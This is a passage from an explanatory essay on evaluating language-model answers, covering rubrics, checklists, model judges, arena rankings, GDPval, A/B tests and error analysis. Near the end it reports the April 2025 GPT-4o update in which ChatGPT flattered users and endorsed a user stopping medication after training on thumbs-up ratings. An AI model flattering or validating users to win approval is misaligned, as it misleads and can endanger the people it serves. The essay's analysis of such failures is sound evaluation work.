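An answer that sends the parent to a doctor in plain language but also suggests aspirin earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 available points, or 30%. Without the aspirin, it would earn 70%.

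Negative points lower the score of an answer that makes a dangerous suggestion, but the answer can still offset them by meeting other criteria. If it meets all three positive criteria and suggests aspirin, it scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. An answer that uses too much jargon and only tells the parent to get urgent care scores 50%. The second answer is clearly safer for a baby, since aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children. A mandatory item would rank the second answer higher.

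According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grading agreed with doctors' grading about as closely as doctors agreed with each other. This is more reassuring if doctors agree closely. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that on MedHELM, another set of medical tests, a panel of model judges reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Neither figure is high. HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of HealthBench, uses only 34 important criteria that several physicians had validated.

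In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples come from doctors trying to find weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder points out that OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it.

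Physicians wrote *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. In a separate comparison on 250 cases, two groups of physicians graded answers from 11 models. One group judged that the answers met 51% of the criteria, and the other judged that they met 54%.

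Zheng and colleagues checked that the models' scores don't simply reflect the length of their answers, so the models may cover more of what matters. But a list of everything an ideal answer could include gives credit for each extra point, and a busy doctor may reasonably stop after the most important ones. A team that uses such a list should have its own experts answer some of the questions before deciding what counts as a good score.

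Zheng and colleagues set a threshold of 10 criteria, based on the physicians' average. An answer that meets fewer than 10 scores zero. One that meets 10 gets 1/21 of full credit, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. The rule is meant to deny credit to answers that make scattered points but miss the substance of a case. Under it, the score of the best model, GPT-5.2, fell from 52.1% to 32.9%.

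That drop is less informative than it looks because the formula gives every imperfect answer a lower score than the plain percentage does. An answer that meets 15 criteria, for example, gets 50% on the plain measure and 6/21, or 29%, on the new one. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those specific to the case, which is better evidence of missing substance. A threshold also doesn't show which criteria an answer missed, so it doesn't replace mandatory items. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

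These lists take a long time to write. Each *ClinConsensus* case, including its criteria, took physicians 8 to 16 hours, plus 2 to 4 for review. A shop with one refund policy can use the same list for thousands of answers, so it would make up the writing time much sooner.

### Tests on people and on model judges

Most studies of whether checklists help have used models as judges. Lee and colleagues had 12 models rate summaries and chat replies, either on a scale or with a checklist. With the checklist, agreement between the models rose from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on chat replies, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The scale scores came from G-Eval, a widely used method in which a model reasons before giving a number.

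The models' scores usually came closer to human ratings as well. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large's, already the highest, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. A few correlations fell, including Mistral-Small's on chat replies, which went from 0.58 to 0.47.

Lee and colleagues also had three people use their checklist to judge the relevance of 100 summaries. The three reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.53. No comparable group used a scale, so this result doesn't show whether the checklist improved agreement. Lee and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.7 for the people who originally rated these summaries on a scale, but those were different raters following a different procedure. The comparison doesn't establish that checklists reduce agreement, and it gives no support to the claim that they increase it.

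The human test also casts some doubt on the claim that checklists are quick. The checklist had about 25 questions for each of four qualities, so each person in another part of the study had to give about 2,000 answers for 20 summaries. At five seconds per question, this would take almost three hours.

The better evidence on human raters comes from Google Research, which broke broad rating questions about health answers into yes-or-no questions. TheNote's *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, a summary of the work, reports that raters agreed significantly more than with ordinary rating scales and took less than half the time. The results may differ from those of the *CheckEval* exercise because Google deliberately kept the number of questions small.

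Writing a new checklist for every request would be impractical for people, so several methods use a language model to do it. In TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model turns each instruction into a short list of yes-or-no questions, and a model judge answers them. For a request to write a 250-word recommendation letter, one question might be whether the letter has about 250 words. Cook and colleagues found that these checklists brought model judges' assessments closer to human judgements.

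Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether that benefit is general. They had eight models judge answers with no checklist, with a checklist every time, or with one only when a model's repeated judgements were inconsistent. They used six ways of writing the checklists, including TICK's prompt. The models chose the better of two answers in one task and scored single answers from 1 to 5 in the other. The researchers compared the models' judgements only with existing human labels, so they did not directly test whether checklists help people.

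When models chose between two answers, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and list. Six of the eight models did worst with no checklist. When models scored single answers, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No way of writing the lists was best throughout, so a team that wants to use checklists with a model judge has to test them on its own task. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a software library that combines several of these methods, also tells users to expect to revise the library's prompts for new subjects.

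Furuhashi and colleagues also examined questions that moved a model's scores away from human scores. They judged more than 85% of a sample of these questions to be usable, and 77% of those overlapped with questions that people had written for the same tasks. The human scores may be partly responsible for the disagreement. If people gave the refund reply a high score because they hadn't noticed the missing receipt, a judge whose checklist covered the receipt would be marked down for disagreeing with them, even though it was right. For the easier half of the scored answers, the correlation between the human experts was only 0.353.

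### Steps before release

A release checklist applies to the system as a whole and to the people responsible for it. The refund assistant's might include these steps:

- The returns manager has confirmed that the policy document is current.
- Two raters have applied the output checklist to 100 recent answers, and none failed a mandatory item.
- Someone has rerun the saved test questions since the last change to the prompt.

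The checklist assigns each task to someone and records whether they did it. Without one, everyone on a busy team can assume that somebody else checked the policy. An empty box makes the omission visible before release.

*When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) proposes a minimum set of tests for different kinds of application. A team starts by turning vague requirements into things it can check. "Accurate" might mean that retrieved documents support every claim, that dates and numbers match the source, and that the system declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. The team then collects 50 to 200 test cases and reruns them after every change.

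In one experiment, Commey replaced task-specific prompts with generic rules that seemed like an improvement. Llama 3 8B, a small model, got better at following instructions, but the number of its document-based answers that met the requirements fell from 14 of 15 (93.3%) to 12 (80%). The result illustrates how an edit can damage something its author wasn't thinking about, but with so few cases, it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

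The experiment also doesn't compare teams that use release checklists with teams that don't. The argument for these checklists rests mostly on common sense, which is probably enough to justify quick steps like checking the date on a policy. A step that delays release by a month needs better evidence that it catches problems.

### What a list misses

A checklist covers only the faults its writers thought to ask about. The six questions for the refund assistant did not cover the receipt, and adding a seventh fixed that, but the next fault may be one nobody has imagined. Release checklists have the same limit. In 2025, OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

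People can also tick boxes without thinking. Lee and colleagues word their questions so that "yes" is always good, which makes the answers easy to add up. But a rater who ticks "yes" to every question without reading leaves the same record as a careful rater who has read a perfect answer. To guard against this, a team can ask raters to copy the policy sentence that supports each "yes", or include an answer with a known fault and see who catches it. For a release checklist, the team can require the name of the person who did the check and a link to the result. These measures take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for the most important items.

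Some qualities don't divide well into yes-or-no questions. Imagine a refund reply that begins "We acknowledge your loss" and then lists the steps. It passes all three tone questions because it acknowledges the loss, avoids celebration and uses simple words, yet many widows would find it cold. More questions might help, but tone depends on how the parts of an answer work together. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem with long texts. If the first half is clear and the second is confused, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether the text is clear.

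Dividing tone into parts also doesn't guarantee that people can judge each part. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, rated three aspects of a response: how far it soothed users, helped them see their situation differently, and endorsed what they said. Experts were least consistent in judging endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 and a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

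Tone may still be measurable. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), models applied human rating criteria to several kinds of text. Their scores correlated with human scores at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on two sets of chat replies, where quality depends partly on tone and empathy, but at below 0.3 on summaries of biomedical papers. Many of these criteria used scales instead of yes-or-no questions. A sensible compromise for the refund assistant is a checklist for groundedness and completeness, where each question has a definite answer in the policy, and a short scale with written descriptions for tone.

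### Criteria drift

The procedure so far assumes that a team knows what it wants before it starts reading. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't. They asked nine practitioners to use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for those criteria while the user marks outputs as good or bad. The task was to judge a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

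Participants changed their criteria as they read, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to pass any output in which most items were. Another participant, who hadn't considered whether "Nike" should count if the tweet only contained "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

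People's criteria drift as they read outputs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write a checklist first and apply it afterwards. They need criteria to judge outputs, but can only find out what those criteria are by reading outputs. Drift also makes early judgements inconsistent with later ones. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

Relaxing a rule calls for more care than adding a question. Adding a question about receipts after seeing an answer that left them out is an improvement. Relaxing "all" to "most" could also be an improvement if the original rule was too strict, but it could mean that the rater has got used to a fault. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which studied how experts, ordinary users and models develop criteria, raises this question about its own participants, who may have been discovering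 what they really valued or merely reacting to the outputs in front of them. For the refund assistant, a team that has read 100 invented payment dates might start to see them as normal. Before relaxing the rule, the team should ask the accounts department whether the dates are right.

Supporters of checklists reply that a list should be rebuilt from the failures people observe. The team reads a batch of answers without a list, notes what is wrong with each, groups similar faults and writes a question for each group. A participant in Shankar's study suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

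Shankar and colleagues found some evidence that human involvement produces better checklists. They compared EvalGen, using criteria they had chosen themselves, with a fully automatic tool. On 100 machine-written product descriptions, their four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, compared with 49% for the automatic tool's nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. But on 84 sets of notes from medical calls, both lists caught only a third of the bad outputs. Some of these misses may be errors by the automatic checks, so the figures don't measure how well people would do with the same criteria.

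A team that rebuilds its list should test the new questions on answers it hasn't read yet, to see whether they work beyond the examples that inspired them. It should also regrade some old answers. Suppose the shop adds its receipt question in March and the pass rate falls from 90% to 70%. Grading February's answers with the March list would show whether the assistant got worse or had been leaving out the receipt all along.

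## The case for asking which answer people prefer

If people see the stiff "We acknowledge your loss" reply next to a warmer one with the same steps, most will probably choose the warmer one, even if they can't explain why. Some evaluators therefore skip the list of qualities and ask people which of two answers they prefer.

Supporters of asking which answer people prefer argue that it is closer to how users experience an answer. A customer reads the whole reply and either feels helped or doesn't, rather than judging groundedness and tone separately. Choosing is also easier than scoring, because raters only have to compare two replies, not remember what a 3 out of 5 means. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) calls comparison "generally less demanding", although that remark is about model judges.

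A preference can also reflect qualities that nobody listed in a rubric. A rater who sees a new kind of bad answer can vote against it without waiting for someone to revise the rubric. LMArena, which ran a public website for comparing models, described human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and gave this as a reason to let everyone contribute.

### Blind comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

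In a blind side-by-side comparison, two systems answer the same prompt, and a rater reads both answers without knowing which system wrote which. The rater picks the one they prefer or declares a tie. The team randomises which answer appears on the left, in case raters favour one side.

If a team is comparing only two versions of its refund assistant, it can simply report how often each one wins. With dozens of systems, win rates mislead, because a system that has faced only weak opponents will look strong. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this by giving every system a strength. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

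P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Equal strengths give a chance of 0.5. To estimate the strengths, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert them to the scale of chess ratings, on which a win rate corresponds to this gap:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

If A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, the gap between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36), or about 100 points. If B also beats C 64% of the time, A is about 200 points above C, and the rating model predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

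*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind such predictions. The comparisons must be an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons must connect every system to every other, and preferences must be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Real preferences can violate the last assumption. People might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its warmth, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle.

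A single rating can also hide disagreement between people. A 50% win rate could mean that customers don't care which version they get, or that half strongly want short replies and half strongly want long ones.

Preference ratings are also relative, so if both versions of the refund assistant omit the receipt, one of them will still win. A team deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know whether its answers are good enough, and a comparison with another flawed version can't establish that.

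### The public arena and its style correction

The best-known use of the method began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or a tie. Because visitors keep bringing new prompts, developers can't memorise the answers as they could with a fixed test.

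A rating's margin of error shrinks as votes accumulate. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Claude Fable 5 led the general ranking in early September 2026 with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes.

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Arena's researchers suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. That August, they introduced a correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It added four style features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

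The correction gives each feature its own strength, as if it were another competitor. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the calculation credits some of those wins to length and lowers the ratings of models that write at length. The measure of length is relative:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This measure gives a difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) more weight when the answers are short. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02.

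Length mattered far more than formatting. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't fully separate style from substance. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and better, so correcting for length may discount wins that the model earned. The same could happen to a refund reply that is longer because it mentions the receipt. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials to isolate the effect of length.

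In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. This version makes sense for someone who wants to know which model reasons best. But tone is one of the qualities under review for the refund assistant, so a shop that corrected for it would remove part of what it wanted to measure.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues studied about two million arena comparisons involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They mainly objected that some companies could privately test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

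Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because every score includes some luck. Suppose each variant's rating has a margin of error of about 20 points (a standard deviation of about 10). The higher of two identical variants' scores will then be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

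Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can pick its luckier score benefits from noise. Arena's objection to the size of the claimed effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing and reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depended on how much they assumed the variants would differ. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

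The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena's 11 points come from luck, which new votes will correct. But variants also differ in ways that voters notice, and new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes. Arena sees this as a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies end up with models that suit the arena and little else, a concern that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also raises.

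Singh and colleagues had some evidence that models can overfit to the arena. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge. The experiment therefore can't show how many places a model would gain on the public ranking, but a large gain on arena-style prompts and little gain elsewhere is consistent with overfitting.

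The critics also estimated that Google and OpenAI had together received about 40% of the arena's data, compared with about 30% for 83 models with openly available weights. Arena said that it offered private testing to everyone and that large companies submitted more models because they built more. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena ran the leaderboard and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had models on it.

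Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, perhaps at three per company. Arena promised less. It would label retired models clearly, and if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The provisional mark addresses scores raised by luck, but not those raised by tuning to voters' tastes.

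Arena has since announced $150 million in funding, and Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. Sacra infers that the early customers were mostly AI labs and large enterprises, so Arena probably earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

The leading models now have similar ratings. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家 lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. With a 7-point gap, voters would choose the leader over the runner-up about 51% of the time. They would choose it over Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, only about 56% of the time. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had the same rating as its older Claude Opus 4.6. A shop choosing a model for refund replies would learn more by comparing a few candidates on its own customers' questions than from this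 ranking.

### GDPval

Anyone can vote on Arena, whether or not they know the subject. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals compare work from their own occupations. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck.

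For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the human's, without being told which was which, and explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Choosing between two pieces of work may be easier than scoring them, but it still takes a long time if the expert has to check the calculations.

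Two experts agreed 71% of the time on average. The measure counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and gives partial credit when one expert declares a tie and the other doesn't. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would score 50%, so 71% shows real but modest agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues don't give a figure corrected for chance. They argue that measures such as kappa apply less directly to ordered scores, although statisticians have versions of kappa for such scores.

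The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. It stood out for appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, and did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and led on plain text. When it lost, it was mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs.

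The researchers then told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by converting each page to an image and looking at it. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since the new prompt also asked for checks on correctness, but presentation clearly influenced the experts. Some of that influence is appropriate, because a client can't use a slide with its text cut off. But overall win rates can't show how much of Claude's lead over GPT-5 came from better content and how much from better presentation.

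The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to judge how serious GPT-5's losses were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% rated catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The most common verdict was that the model's work was usable but weaker. A win rate counts all of these as identical losses, so two models with the same win rate could pose very different risks.

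Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 83.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). The test becomes less useful for telling models apart once they match or beat the human work most of the time, though Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that models could then be compared with stronger models instead of humans.

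The expense has also led researchers to replace the experts with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a model to make the same kind of blind comparison. In a consistency check, pairs of model judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time.

### Preferences from live users

Once a product has users, a team can collect preferences without recruiting raters. The simplest way is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and track the share of positive ratings. This costs almost nothing and covers the questions people really ask. However, most users never click, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. If the refund assistant sends 10,000 replies and gets 200 ratings, 160 of them positive, the shop can report 80% approval, but it doesn't know what users thought of the other 9,800 replies.

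In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares outcomes, such as the share of positive ratings, how many users come back, or how many customers have to contact the shop again about the same refund. Each user sees only one version, so users don't compare the two directly as Arena's voters do. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so the team can attribute a reliable difference in outcomes to the change it made.

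Detecting small differences takes a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in positive ratings from 80% to 82%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 6,000 ratings for each version. If only 2% of replies get a rating, it would need about 300,000 replies per version. A large company can reach that number in hours, but a small shop might never reach it.

Live behaviour can also be used to check preferences gathered in advance. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval results with business customers' use of the company's models. In departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the share of usage going to OpenAI's most capable models tended to grow faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.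 With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or none. Usage also depends on price, habit and what an employer allows.

### Missing reasons and unchecked falsehoods

If customers prefer version B of the refund assistant to version A in 60% of comparisons, the shop should probably use B, but the preference doesn't show whether B won because it mentioned the receipt, sounded kinder or used shorter sentences. To improve B further, the shop has to read the answers or ask people for their reasons, as GDPval did.

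Researchers can also use statistics to look for the reasons behind people's preferences. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and scored a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities. They calculated how well differences in those scores predicted which answer people had chosen. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41, while factuality had only 0.05. Together, the nine qualities predicted 68% of choices correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

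These weights don't prove that people are indifferent to truth. Software scored the qualities, and errors in its factuality scores would make truth look less important than it was. Relevance even had a negative weight, −0.31, although people surely don't prefer irrelevant answers. Most of the sampled preferences also came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers judged other people's comments. But we would expect a low weight for factuality if voters rarely check facts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji also found a bias in how people rate answers with factual errors.

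A false statement doesn't hurt an answer in a preference test if raters don't check it, and it may even help. Suppose one kind reply about a refund promises payment in five working days, while another, equally kind, admits that the policy gives no date. Many customers would choose the first. If they could rate the reply, they would probably press thumbs-up as soon as they read the promise, and few would return to change their rating when the money didn't arrive. Flattery can also win votes, as OpenAI learned from its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

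An A/B test can catch the false promise if the team measures an outcome that depends on it, such as the number of customers who complain about late payment within a month. For comparisons before release, a team can first check the facts and remove every reply that omits the receipt or makes an unsupported promise. Raters then choose only between the replies that remain.

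## The case for informal review by people who know the product

Some evaluators put the most trust in experienced people who use a system freely and report whatever bothers them. They argue that rubrics and checklists only cover what somebody has already thought of. A returns manager who has dealt with upset customers for ten years may notice within minutes that the refund assistant talks to everyone as if they were in a good mood, even if nobody asked her to rate that. She can also start the day a new version is ready, before the team has written a rubric or hired a rater.

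In the loose form of informal review, usually called a vibe check, people chat with the system and give their impressions. In the disciplined form, called error analysis, they read records of conversations, write down what went wrong and count the faults.

### Vibe checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an informal review before each launch, in which experienced model designers spend significant time talking to the new model. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and they check whether the replies feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI admits that this involves "judgment and taste", and hopes it will catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss.

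Many users do something similar. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people and found that 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts or tasks. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared models side by side. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. The researchers recruited volunteers on social media, and nearly all were AI experts or other technical people, so the practice is probably less common among the general public.

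Experts can notice when something is missing from an answer, which is hard to write a test for in advance. In The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, a physician, Wachter, reviews ChatGPT's replies to medical questions. One question was about fainting with abdominal pain, whose causes can range from dehydration to a life-threatening heart rhythm. A doctor would ask about fever, chest pain and recent travel before giving advice, but ChatGPT asked nothing. A rater who checked each statement in its answer could have found them all true and not noticed the missing questions. OpenAI told the newspaper that its newer models were much better at asking follow-up questions, but when the reporter tried the same question on the latest version in mid-November 2025, it still didn't ask what the user meant by fainting.

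### Reading logs and counting faults

Error analysis takes longer than a vibe check but leaves a record that other people can use. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. Shankar also led the study that identified criteria drift, which is less of a problem in error analysis because reviewers don't have to set criteria beforehand.

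The reviewer starts with a sample of traces, full records of what a user asked and what the system did in response. She reads each trace and notes in her own words anything that went wrong. Then she sorts the notes into failure types and counts each type. Husain and Shankar recommend giving this job to one person who knows the subject, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a practitioner's guide, advises reviewers to derive the types from the notes and investigate causes later.

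Teams are often tempted to skip reading their data. In *Evals*, Husain (2024) describes advising the developer of a text-message service for people who look after elderly or disabled relatives. The developer had started with metrics before looking at his data. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) still lists writing a rubric before reading any logs as a common mistake.

Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first fault in each trace, because an early mistake often causes later ones. Suppose the returns manager reads 40 of the refund assistant's conversations and finds nothing wrong with 22. In five of the others, the customer wanted to exchange a coat for a larger size and the assistant explained how to get a refund. Everything after that misunderstanding was useless to the customer, so the manager can record it as the only fault and go to the next conversation.

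The rule works less well for faults that have nothing to do with each other. If a reply opens with "Great news" and then leaves out the receipt, the manager would record only the greeting. Husain and Shankar also allow reviewers to note every independent fault if they have time, and in this invented sample it changes the order:

| Failure type | Conversations, first fault only | Conversations, all independent faults |
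|---|---|---|
| Cheerful tone with an upset customer | 6 | 6 |
| Explains refunds to someone who wants an exchange | 5 | 5 |
| Promises a payment date | 4 | 7 |
| Leaves out the receipt | 3 | 9 |

The missing receipt is the least common fault under the first method and the most common under the second. A shop that used only the first method would probably start by fixing the greeting.

None of the refund assistant's checklist questions would have caught the exchange problem, which supports the case for reading logs.

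Software can take over some of the reading. Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to annotate at least 30 traces themselves, then have an AI agent search the rest for similar faults, which the reviewers accept or reject. Reviewers should stop when more traces no longer reveal new types of fault or change the existing types. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces as a guide.

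Once the agent chooses which conversations to read, the counts no longer show how common a fault is. The manager found a missing receipt in 9 of 40 conversations, or about 23%. If the agent then picks 20 more that seem likely to have the same fault, and 16 do, her total becomes 25 of 60, or about 42%, although the assistant has gotten no worse. To estimate how often customers get a bad reply, she has to count faults in a random sample.

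Using one reviewer is quick and avoids long arguments over definitions, but the shop will have no failure type for any fault she overlooks or has got used to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company overruling its informal reviewers is the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. At the time, OpenAI reviewed new versions in four ways:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure such things as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
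- Expert testers did vibe checks.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm by malicious users, and also at answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. In one of them, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to score the model's replies during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

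The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no evaluation for sycophancy and hadn't told the testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' vague unease, and they launched the update because users had responded well.

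The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports that ChatGPT praised a deliberately absurd business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. In another report, a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

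By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that its testers had been noticing a problem that its other measures missed.

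The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it used much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign that the model was good. If users reward flattery, the training will produce more of it and the model will score better in the test. The expert testers weren't judging by those ratings, so they had a chance of noticing problems that the ratings didn't show.

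Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, argues that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, but that is easy to say in hindsight. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in a year, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If testers had felt uneasy about every update, ignoring them would have been reasonable.

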